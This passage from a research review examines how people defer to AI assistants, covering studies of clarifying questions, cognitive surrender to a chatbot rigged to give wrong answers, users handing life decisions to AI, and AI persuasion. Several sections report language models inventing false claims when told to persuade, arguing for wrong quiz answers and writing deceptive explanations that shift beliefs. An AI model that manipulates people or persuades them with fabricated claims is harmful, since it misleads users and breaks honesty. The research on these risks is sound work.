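Chu-Carroll and Brown's distinction between leading the talk and leading the plan formed the basis of an experiment in *The Effects of System Initiative during Conversational Collaborative Search* (2022). Twenty-seven pairs of students who knew each other chose a dinner menu, a holiday and a volunteering project, discussing each for up to 15 minutes on Slack, a chat program. They couldn't search the web themselves. Instead they sent requests to "Max", a searchbot that a librarian operated from another room. The students knew that Max was a person, so their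 expectations would not vary with its apparent intelligence. Each pair worked with three versions of Max:

- **No initiative.** Max answered each request with a single search result.
- **Dialogue initiative.** Max could first ask clarifying questions, such as what price the students considered cheap.
- **Dialogue and task initiative.** Max could also suggest options or things to consider, and could join the conversation uninvited.

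The students reported less effort when Max asked clarifying questions than when it only returned results (by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale), and each pair exchanged about 15 fewer messages. A few students complained that Max asked too many questions.

Suggestions had clearer drawbacks and a clear benefit. Students found Max more disruptive when it could make suggestions than when it could only return results (by 0.92 points) or only ask questions (by 0.72 points). They were also more frustrated and less aware of what their partner was doing than when Max could only return results. But they considered about 0.7 more aspects of each decision, such as the equipment a recipe needs. They still rated Max lower on finding everything they needed than when it only asked questions, possibly because its suggestions had alerted them to more things they needed.

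The experiment did not score the students' choices, so it does not show whether considering more aspects led to better ones. Without a reported count of how many of Max's suggestions the students adopted, it is also unclear whether they thought more for themselves or simply followed the librarian. Some of the disruption probably came from a third party interrupting a discussion between friends. A person writing alone to an assistant is already waiting for its reply and may mind a suggestion less.

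Even a clarifying question can change the plan. One student said Max had asked about fillings, which the pair had not thought about. The question gave the students another decision to make about the menu, although the experiment's definitions treated it only as a check that Max had understood the request.

### Training an assistant to ask useful questions

Developers often train assistants by rewarding single replies that look helpful. This discourages questions, because a question delivers nothing yet. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, describe a training method that rewards a reply for what happens later in the conversation:

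1. The assistant produces a possible reply.
2. Another language model plays the user, with a goal that the assistant can't see, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns. They can do this several times from the same point.
3. A formula scores each resulting conversation.
4. The average score becomes the reward for the original reply, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely.

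The score has three parts:

score = task success − length penalty + interactivity

Task success is how well the final result matches a known target, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to 1. A language model rates interactivity, or how engaging the conversation is for the user, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the assistant writes Nadia's three slogans immediately. Three simulated continuations score 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, an average of 0.5, because the assistant guesses the right customers only once. If it first asks who will buy the lunch box, the continuations might score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, an average of 0.8. Training would then favour asking the question, whereas a reward based only on task success in the current reply would give the question zero.

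Wu and colleagues applied the method to a small version of Llama, Meta's language model, and tested it with 201 online workers who wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements. Each worker had at least eight exchanges with the trained assistant, the original model, or the original model with an instruction to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the original model, and the work took 10.4% less time. The work also took 15.6% less time than with the model instructed to ask questions. One user criticised that model for repeating the same questions "over and over". Asking more questions therefore helps users only if the questions are worth answering.

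The experiment did not measure whether users evaluated the assistant's contributions. One user complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another praised the trained one for "making you think of things you never thought of". These comments hint that the trained model prompted more reflection, but users also rated the quality of their own documents, and people can enjoy being guided without evaluating the guidance.

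In another test, the researchers gave models ambiguous and clear questions and recorded whether each model asked for clarification or answered. They treated ambiguous questions as the signal and used d′ to measure how well each model distinguished them from clear ones.

| Model | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 16% | 10% | 0.32 |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% | 0.66 |
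| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% | 0.69 |

Training made the small model better at telling when to ask, but no better than GPT-4o. The main difference was that it was much more willing to ask, which led to a needless question in more than a quarter of the clear cases. The extra questions may be worthwhile if a wrong guess would waste an hour of work, but not if the user could correct it in a few words.

The reward also assumes that the user has a settled goal. In the document task, the simulated user wants an article that already exists, and success depends on how closely the result matches that article's wording. The assistant therefore learns to draw out what the user already wants. But Nadia may not yet know whether she is selling to parents or office workers, and the options the assistant lists could influence her decision. The formula does not distinguish a plan she thought of from one the assistant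 led her to.

### How readily assistants ask and leave decisions to users

Newer assistants ask for missing information much more readily than older ones. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 500 invented requests that each lacked crucial information. Another model scored the replies out of ten, deducting four points, for example, if the questions didn't address the most important gap. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 older models scored below 10%. The newest models in the test, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%.

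These scores can't be compared with the low rate of clarification in Shaikh and colleagues' logs, because every request was incomplete by design. Small changes in wording can also change the scores a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) scored 66.9%, but almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit, lowered its score.

The benchmark also tested whether assistants would ask questions instead of giving answers when a learner asked for help working something out without being told the solution. For instance, a statistics student wanted to understand why a measure of fit kept falling as more variables went into a model. Assistants scored 33.5% on average. They typically explained the steps and then stated the answer anyway, so even users who ask for a tutor's questions may not get them.

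In another set of requests, the user asked the assistant to make an important life decision, such as whether to leave a job, and said they would act on its reply. Replies that left the decision to the user scored highly. The average score was 39.2%, and the typical reply expressed some hesitation before recommending a course of action. xAI's models averaged 17.8%, the lowest of five developers, although its Grok 4 was among the models most likely to ask clarifying questions. The company average covers several models, and Grok 4 may have scored higher than the others. Still, a developer can train an assistant to ask for details without training it to leave the decision to the user.

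Sturgeon and colleagues compared the model's scores with ratings by 468 people. The model agreed with the average human rating better than individual people agreed with the average of the others (0.58 versus 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the scoring, but the low agreement among people also shows how much they disagree about what supports a user's control. The benchmark covers only one reply per request, so it doesn't show what users do after the assistant asks a question.

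### When a question takes over the agenda

The effect of a question depends on what the user has to do to answer it. If the assistant asks Nadia, "Early July or late July?", she only has to choose a detail within its plan, and by choosing she moves the launch from September without having decided to. To answer "What would you lose by launching in July?", she has to weigh the plan itself and may reject it.

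An assistant could also ask for the user's view before giving its own. If it asked Nadia, "What were you planning to charge, and why?", she would have an independent price to compare with $45, much as the radiologists had their own diagnosis. The assistant would still have chosen price as the subject, and she might stick to her first figure. But the question would take her only a few seconds to answer, and it suits a conversation better than a form that blocks the suggestion.

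As a different safeguard, Fogliato and colleagues propose requiring radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with a high-confidence AI prediction about a critical finding. This could improve the reasoning behind disagreements, but it would also make agreeing easier than disagreeing. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove that imbalance but create more work for radiologists.

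Researchers could test whether people judge an assistant's proposals better when it asks for their view first. All users would get the same assistant, with the same mixture of right and wrong proposals, but it would ask a randomly chosen half for their view before making each one. Comparing how often each group followed the right and the wrong proposals would show whether asking first helped users tell them apart or only made them less likely to follow any. Researchers could also count the subjects that users raised themselves, to see whether the extra questions led them to raise fewer.

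## How often people follow wrong answers, and how well they judge their own scrutiny

If an assistant gives right and wrong answers at random, researchers can see how well its users tell them apart. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using a chatbot that people were free to ignore. Across three experiments and a small extra online sample, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a similar puzzle, invented for this report, a lunch box and its lid cost $44 together, and the box costs $40 more than the lid. When asked what the lid costs, many people first think of $4, but the right answer is $2, because the box then costs $42.

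The chatbot ran on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave were looking for what they call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand one step to a tool and keep reasoning themselves, as an accountant does with a calculator.

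### Two figures for following wrong answers

In the first experiment, 121 people had no chatbot and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The other 238 opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The formula for sensitivity gives

d′ = z(92.7%) − z(79.8%) ≈ 1.45 − 0.83 = 0.62

Their bias, c, was about −1.14, so they were much like Omar, the invented user who accepts nearly everything, but slightly better at telling good answers from bad.

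Shaw points out in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that the 79.8% covers only the puzzles on which people chose to ask the chatbot. People opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to give a wrong answer, so they consulted it and followed its wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

Shaw and Nave also report that people followed wrong answers 73.2% of the time. Like the previous figure, this one counts only puzzles on which people asked the AI, but it pools all the experiments. One group earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. That group followed only about 58% of the wrong answers, which lowers the average. In the other 26.8% of cases, people rejected the wrong answer and usually found the right one (19.7% of all cases) rather than making a different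 mistake (7.1%).

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of 485 people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and immediately learned whether they were right. The table gives the follow rates when people opened the chatbot, and d′ and c calculated from those rates.

| Group | Follows when right | Follows when wrong | d′ | c |
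|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

The three groups without a time limit or rewards did nearly the same task, but their d′ ranged from 0.19 to 0.62. The first experiment took place in a university laboratory and the others mostly or entirely online, which may explain part of the difference. The 0.62 is therefore a rough measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and it may be too high.

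People solved fewer puzzles under time pressure, with or without the chatbot. The effect of time pressure on deference is less clear. The negative d′ suggests that hurried people could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, but the change could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Shaw and Nave also counted unanswered puzzles as wrong, so some people who failed to follow a right answer may have run out of time. The results also differ between analyses. In the second experiment, hurried people followed wrong answers slightly less often than the others (72.3% against 74.6%). In the pooled analysis, time pressure made surrender more likely (p = 0.044), and hurried people followed wrong answers 80% of the time, calculated by subtracting the shares for the other outcomes.

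Rewards and feedback had a clearer effect. People followed more of the right answers and far fewer of the wrong ones, so they became better at telling them apart. The radiologists who diagnosed first mostly followed their tool less. Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and the feedback together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The money gave people a reason to check, and the feedback could show them that the chatbot was unreliable, which users outside a laboratory often don't find out.

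The chatbot's wrong answers still lowered accuracy a lot in the rewarded group. Rewards and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one puzzle each participant attempted without the chatbot, but only from 30.7% to 45.5% when a wrong answer from the chatbot was available. The gap between the two conditions therefore grew from about 12 percentage points to about 19.

### Trust, enjoyment of thinking and confidence

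People who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the pooled data, an increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer, rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle, by 4.4. That would raise a 50% chance of following to about 81%. People with a higher need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding thought, were less likely to follow wrong answers. An increase of one standard deviation would lower the same 50% chance to about 32%. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test also resisted wrong answers more often.

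In the first experiment, however, people who enjoy thinking were not clearly better at rejecting a wrong answer once they had asked the chatbot for it (p = 0.41), but they opened the chatbot less often. Part of their advantage may therefore come from working on the puzzle without the chatbot, which would not show up in a study of conversations alone.

Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their answers may partly reflect how helpful the chatbot had seemed. The correlation doesn't prove that trust caused the deference.

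Having the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Those who received more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. Averaged over the chatbot's right and wrong answers, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points. People working alone were overconfident by about 20 points.

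In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately and were equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Still, a confidence rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites similar research by Fernandes and colleagues, in which using a chatbot raised people's confidence in their own ability without a matching rise in skill.

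### Whether the followers had stopped thinking

Shaw and Nave's puzzles make it hard to tell deference from an ordinary mistake, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the one that people tend to think of first. A person who has already settled on $4 for the lid when the chatbot explains why it is $4 counts as having surrendered, although she would have written $4 anyway.

The group without a chatbot makes it possible to estimate how often this happened. When the chatbot had a wrong answer ready, accuracy was 14.3 points lower than without a chatbot (31.5% against 45.8%). If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people opened it, the whole loss fell on 52.8% of the puzzles:

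14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points

Out of every 100 times that people asked the AI for help and got a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 times. They would have been right without it in about 27 of those cases, and wrong anyway in the other 53 or so. The harm is large, but it is about a third of the follow rate.

People may also have had good reason to follow the chatbot. They had no reason to suspect it had been sabotaged, and fewer than half of their own answers were right. Although the chatbot was wrong half the time, it raised average accuracy in the first experiment from 45.8% to about 51%. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have solved about 69% of the puzzles. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best choice when a system is better than its user. The rewarded group, which did well alone, gained nothing from access to the chatbot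 (63.3% with it, 64.2% without).

The label "surrender" also goes beyond what Shaw and Nave observed. In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave describes surrender as the moment when people adopt the AI's decision as their own without realising that they have handed it over. The experiments recorded whether people followed a wrong answer, and Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender. Someone who worked through the puzzle, made the tempting error and then saw that the chatbot gave the same answer would get the same label as someone who copied the answer without reading the question. The first person would be overreliant by the usual definition, because the answer was wrong, but she would not have accepted it uncritically.

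### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Later experiments avoid the problem of the tempting answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle a character drives. The researchers picked a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. Participants could decline to answer, and Shaw and Nave had not measured how often people did that.

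In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined only 6%. The live model had sometimes failed to respond, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. With no money at stake, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI. The effect was about the same whether people requested the answer or it appeared automatically.

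When nothing depended on their answers, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI only 9.2%, so some people with AI must have given up right answers that they knew or could have guessed. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were also more confident (75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 without AI).

Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, the confidence of participants with both AI and money at stake averaged 73.5, so by their own estimate they should have answered. They got only 17% of the questions right. At the published rates of right and wrong answers, someone with AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, and someone without it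 about 8 cents. Still, participants with AI consulted it slightly less often when money was at stake (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4) and got more answers right than those with no money at stake.

Whether it is sensible to delegate to a tool depends on what people know about it at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's behaviour can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know how bad it was and received no feedback from which to learn this. In the researchers' own checks, three newer commercial models often got the same questions right, apart from the one about the vehicle. Someone who has used such a model has some reason to expect it to give the right colour for a football team's shirts. The experiments show that people don't lower their confidence to allow for the chance that an unfamiliar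 program's answers are made up. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show what people would do with an assistant that is usually right.

### Warnings and official chatbots

Customers have even more reason to believe an organisation's own chatbot, because they reasonably take its answers as the organisation's word. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Few of the experiments they review used an organisation's real chatbot. It is still unknown whether people check such chatbots less than they check a search engine.

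Organisations most often respond to the risk with a general warning, but Blanchard and colleagues found only weak and mixed evidence that these warnings work. Medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who didn't. In another experiment, a measure that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly weaken the influence of particular false claims. A survey would have counted that measure as a success, because people would have truthfully reported being more sceptical.

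More specific help seems to work better. In one study of three kinds of task, people found more errors when they had a description of where the system tends to fail. In another experiment, links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. They may have raised the follow rates in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where the chatbot explained every answer.

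### Personal questions that have no right answer

Researchers can't calculate how often people follow wrong answers to questions like "Should I quit my job?", so Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, looked at what people ask for. They distinguished requests for the assistant to make a judgement, which they call oracle use, from requests for help in reaching one's own. The examples below are invented.

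| Task | Oracle use | Help with one's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | "Is my supplier annoyed with me?" | "What else could this message mean?" |
| Judging conduct | "Was I rude to that customer?" | "How might different people see this?" |
| Choosing what to do | "Should I quit my job to run the shop?" | "What are my options?" |
| Writing to someone | "Write her an apology." | "Make my apology shorter." |

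A language model classified about 68,000 messages from two public collections and 140,834 messages from 52 people who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories. In the public collections, more than 90% of requests about understanding people or judging conduct were oracle use. The split was closer to even for requests about choosing and writing. Among the donors, the oracle share rose fairly steadily between December 2022 and August 2026. Its correlation with time was 0.80, which measures how steady the rise was, not how large.

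Oracle use invites the assistant to lead, but the person may not defer to the answer. A woman who asks whether she should quit her job may notice that the reply disappoints her and do the opposite. Cheng and colleagues describe research in which people's reactions to a coin flip revealed what they already wanted. The wording of a request also doesn't reliably show its purpose, since someone who wants considerations on both sides may type "Should I quit?" because it is quicker. Two human readers agreed only moderately well on how to sort a sample of messages (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the model's sorting matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched each other's.

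People seem to hand over more of a decision when they think they are talking to a machine. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about, either with an AI or with someone they believed to be another participant. Oracle use made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. The supposed human was also a language model, which kept the two conversations similar. But the model may have replied differently when it played a person, so people's beliefs about their partner may not account for the whole gap.

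### What people report about their own thinking

Surveys cover real work, unlike the puzzles and film questions, but they depend on what people notice and remember. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information in their jobs, and collected 936 examples of them using generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more.

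This fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people with more trust in AI follow more wrong answers, but several explanations are possible. Confidence in the AI may lead people to stop checking. People who rarely check may also rarely find mistakes, and so become confident. Or the type of task may explain both the confidence and the lack of checking. For example, an assistant will probably tidy up a routine email well, and the task leaves little to think about. Statistical adjustment can account for differences between tasks only as far as the survey measured them.

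Self-reports are also least reliable when people don't notice that their scrutiny has failed. Suppose two workers read an AI's market summary without looking anything up. One feels that she has checked it, while the other realises that he never looked up the figures, so he will report less critical thinking than she does. The survey data don't show whether the answers people accepted were right, so they can't show whether those who reported more thinking caught more errors.

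Cheng and colleagues compared the 52 donors' accounts with their chat histories. Before seeing any analysis, the donors ranked eight ways of using AI for personal matters by how often they used each. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use, when random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. The errors mostly made people look more independent than they were. Asking the assistant to decide came fourth in the donors' combined ranking but first in their histories. Asking it to lay out different perspectives without a verdict came second in their ranking but second to last in their histories.

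The coding could explain part of the mismatch. A donor who asks for a plan for the evening may see this as brainstorming, while the model labels it as handing over a decision. But random disagreements over labels would not explain why donors overestimated the more flattering uses and underestimated the others. The sample is also small and selective. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 met the criteria, and 52 of those completed the study.

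After seeing their results, 35 donors expressed surprise, and 19 said they wanted to rely less on AI to judge for them, while 25 said they used AI about as much as they wanted to. All but one accepted the analysis as accurate, and they could check it against examples from their own conversations. But the analysis was also a language model's judgement about a personal matter, and some donors may have accepted it as readily as they had accepted the AI's judgements in those conversations.

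## Whether more persuasive answers are accepted less critically

An answer can persuade people because it gives good reasons or because it only sounds as if it does. Experiments on persuasion by AI can help to tell these apart, but they measure different outcomes, which don't always occur together. If Nadia preferred to launch in September and prefers July after reading the assistant's case for it, she has changed her mind. She has also made an error if July is the worse month. Her scrutiny has weakened if she examined the case less closely than she would have examined a less persuasive one.

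She may weigh the case carefully and reason soundly but still make an error because the assistant made up its figure of "a third less". She may also skim the case, type "Okay, July", and pick the better month by luck. Most experiments measure whether people change their minds, some measure errors, and very few measure how carefully people examine the answer.

### What theories of persuasion predict

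According to the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, a message can persuade people through arguments they find good when they think about them, or through cues such as how expert the speaker seems or how many arguments there are. Most people use both, but they rely more on cues when they lack the time, knowledge or interest to weigh the arguments.

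Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users may mistake an assistant's citations, structured replies, assertive phrasing and confident tone for signs of reliability. They add that people have limited time and mental capacity, so when a task demands more thought than they can spare, they may use an assistant's output without checking it.

In a more hopeful account from 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that listeners must have ways of protecting themselves from being misled, because people would stop listening to each other if speakers could mislead them too easily. The researchers called this protection epistemic vigilance. Listeners judge the source by whether the speaker is competent and honest, and the content by whether it fits what they already believe.

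These accounts lead to different expectations about what happens to follow rates when an assistant becomes more persuasive.

| What happens | Follow rate for true claims | Follow rate for false claims |
|---|---|---|
| People weigh better arguments | Rises | Rises less, or falls |
| People respond to stronger cues | Rises | Rises about as much |
| People stay vigilant | Rises, but drops once they catch the source in an error | Stays low where a claim clashes with what they know |

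If people weigh better arguments, their ability to tell true claims from false ones (sensitivity, d′) should rise. If they respond to cues, d′ should stay the same while their bias (c) shifts towards accepting claims, whether true or false. An experiment can distinguish these patterns only if it includes both true and false claims and records which ones people adopt.

### Changing minds with more claims

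The largest experiments concern political opinions, where researchers can measure whether people change their minds but usually can't say who ended up right. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model had instructions to move participants towards a set position, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

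They also randomly assigned the models different strategies. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some strategies from research on human persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. Across strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

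Information about the participant mattered much less. Giving a model the participant's initial opinion, their reasons for it or their demographic details added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. This makes it less likely that the profiles in Kelley and colleagues' marketing experiment made the assistant much more persuasive. However, those profiles described how people think and work, and the task was different.

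When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition.

| Per conversation | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
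|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims (calculated) | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims (calculated) | 0.9 | 6.6 |

A person who talked to the most persuasive assistant would therefore have heard about three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

The false claims don't seem to have made these models more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than when told to use real facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found no sign across all the conditions that inaccurate claims added to persuasion, after controlling for the total number of claims. A model that tries to say as much as possible in support of a position probably runs out of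 accurate claims and starts making inaccurate ones.

### Why experts lost to the machine

A year later, several of the same researchers compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), they recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

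The AI models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether this explained the AI's advantage, the researchers made the models write short messages and wait as long as a debater would. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). Listeners also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it.

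This result fits both routes to persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that each claim may add a little evidence, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Either could persuade people who are thinking carefully. But listeners may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would make that number a cue in Petty and Cacioppo's sense.

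Listeners were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to listeners feeling that they had learned a lot. The question about lying asked for an overall impression, so a listener could have doubted a particular figure without calling the partner a liar. But if listeners had noticed many false claims, they should have been more suspicious of the persuaders who made them.

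Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, quick messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate its claims and argue back. If so, its effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders, because opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%, which doesn't support the idea that people had examined the AI's claims less.

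However, this is not strong evidence of equal scrutiny. The 95% interval for the AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original effect. The interval for human persuaders includes zero and also reaches 26%. The remaining effects are too small to show which group's opinion change faded faster.

### Steering people to right and wrong answers

Quizzes show whether persuasion leads to errors. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

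Each question had only two answers, so the accuracy figures also show how often people chose the answer the persuader argued for. The table gives these rates and the d′ and c values calculated from them. The first row shows how often people working alone chose the right and wrong answers.

| Persuader | Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it | d′ | c |
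|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 29.8% | 1.06 | 0 |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 37.6% | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| Claude | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.06 | −0.40 |

Claude was more persuasive than the humans when arguing for either right or wrong answers, but d′ barely changed, as expected if people respond to cues. Its arguments moved people towards both kinds of answer almost equally, so its case for a right answer can't have seemed much more convincing than its case for a wrong one. People still resisted more than half of the wrong answers because they kept using what they already knew, but the conversation did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

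Liu, Salvi and colleagues also report how often people complied with the persuader. Those rates are higher for right answers (88.6% with Claude and 85.1% with humans), and the two-answer format doesn't explain the difference. The compliance rates still lead to a similar conclusion, with a d′ of about 1.3 for Claude and 1.4 for humans. All these figures are averages over people who varied widely, so the small differences in d′ mean little.

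A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 used partly different questions. People working alone answered 75.3% of questions correctly, compared with 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was lower with DeepSeek (about 1.17) than without it (1.37), so the conversation may have made people slightly worse at this.

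The researchers banned web searches and other AI tools, so quiz takers could check answers using only their own knowledge and the persuader's reasoning. But they knew their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, which probably made them more careful than ordinary users.

### Catching the persuader in an error

The same experiments contain some evidence that people were vigilant. At the first question, people complied with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about one point with each further question. Compliance fell mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers, by 1.6 points per question, while the decline when it argued for right answers was small and could have been due to chance.

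Liu, Salvi and colleagues looked at quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. These people had presumably noticed that Claude was unreliable. They complied with it 72.6% of the time before this and 60.5% afterwards. Compliance with DeepSeek also fell, from 67.0% to 57.4%, but compliance with human persuaders hardly changed (60.0% and 59.1%).

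People seem to have become warier of the AI after catching it in an error, though part of the drop may come from how the researchers split the data. The period before someone's first confident rejection contains no confident rejections by definition, so its compliance rate is bound to look high. But this should affect the results for human persuaders too, and their rate stayed almost the same.

It is unclear why people were less forgiving of the AI. Its repetitive style may have made its persuasive techniques easier to recognise, and people often resist techniques they recognise. A language model counted repetitive phrasing in the chats and found far more in the messages of Claude and DeepSeek than in those of human persuaders.

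The evidence on confident language is mixed. Liu, Salvi and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than humans did, and estimate that this accounted for about 1.5 points of its lead in compliance. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that their AI models used fewer such words than human persuaders but were still more persuasive. In their data, the number of claims explained much more than confident wording did, so a confident tone is probably not essential to an AI's advantage.

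### Explanations that support a false label

An assistant can give a wrong answer without explaining it, so researchers need to separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had 589 Americans rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Some saw only the label, while others also saw a reason that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had written to support the label.

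A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Wrong explanations therefore misled people, although much of the harm came from the label.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones, and they suggest that false stories may be more novel or emotional. But the rating scale left more room for change after deceptive explanations. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. The larger change therefore doesn't prove that people found the false reasons more convincing, and the researchers had not planned this comparison.

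Logically invalid explanations had less influence, so participants must have paid some attention to the reasoning. The researchers counted an explanation as valid if its reason, if true, would support the label. In an invented example, a headline says that a mayor opened a bridge in person. "This is false because the mayor was abroad that day" would be a valid explanation, but "This is false because bridges are expensive" would not.

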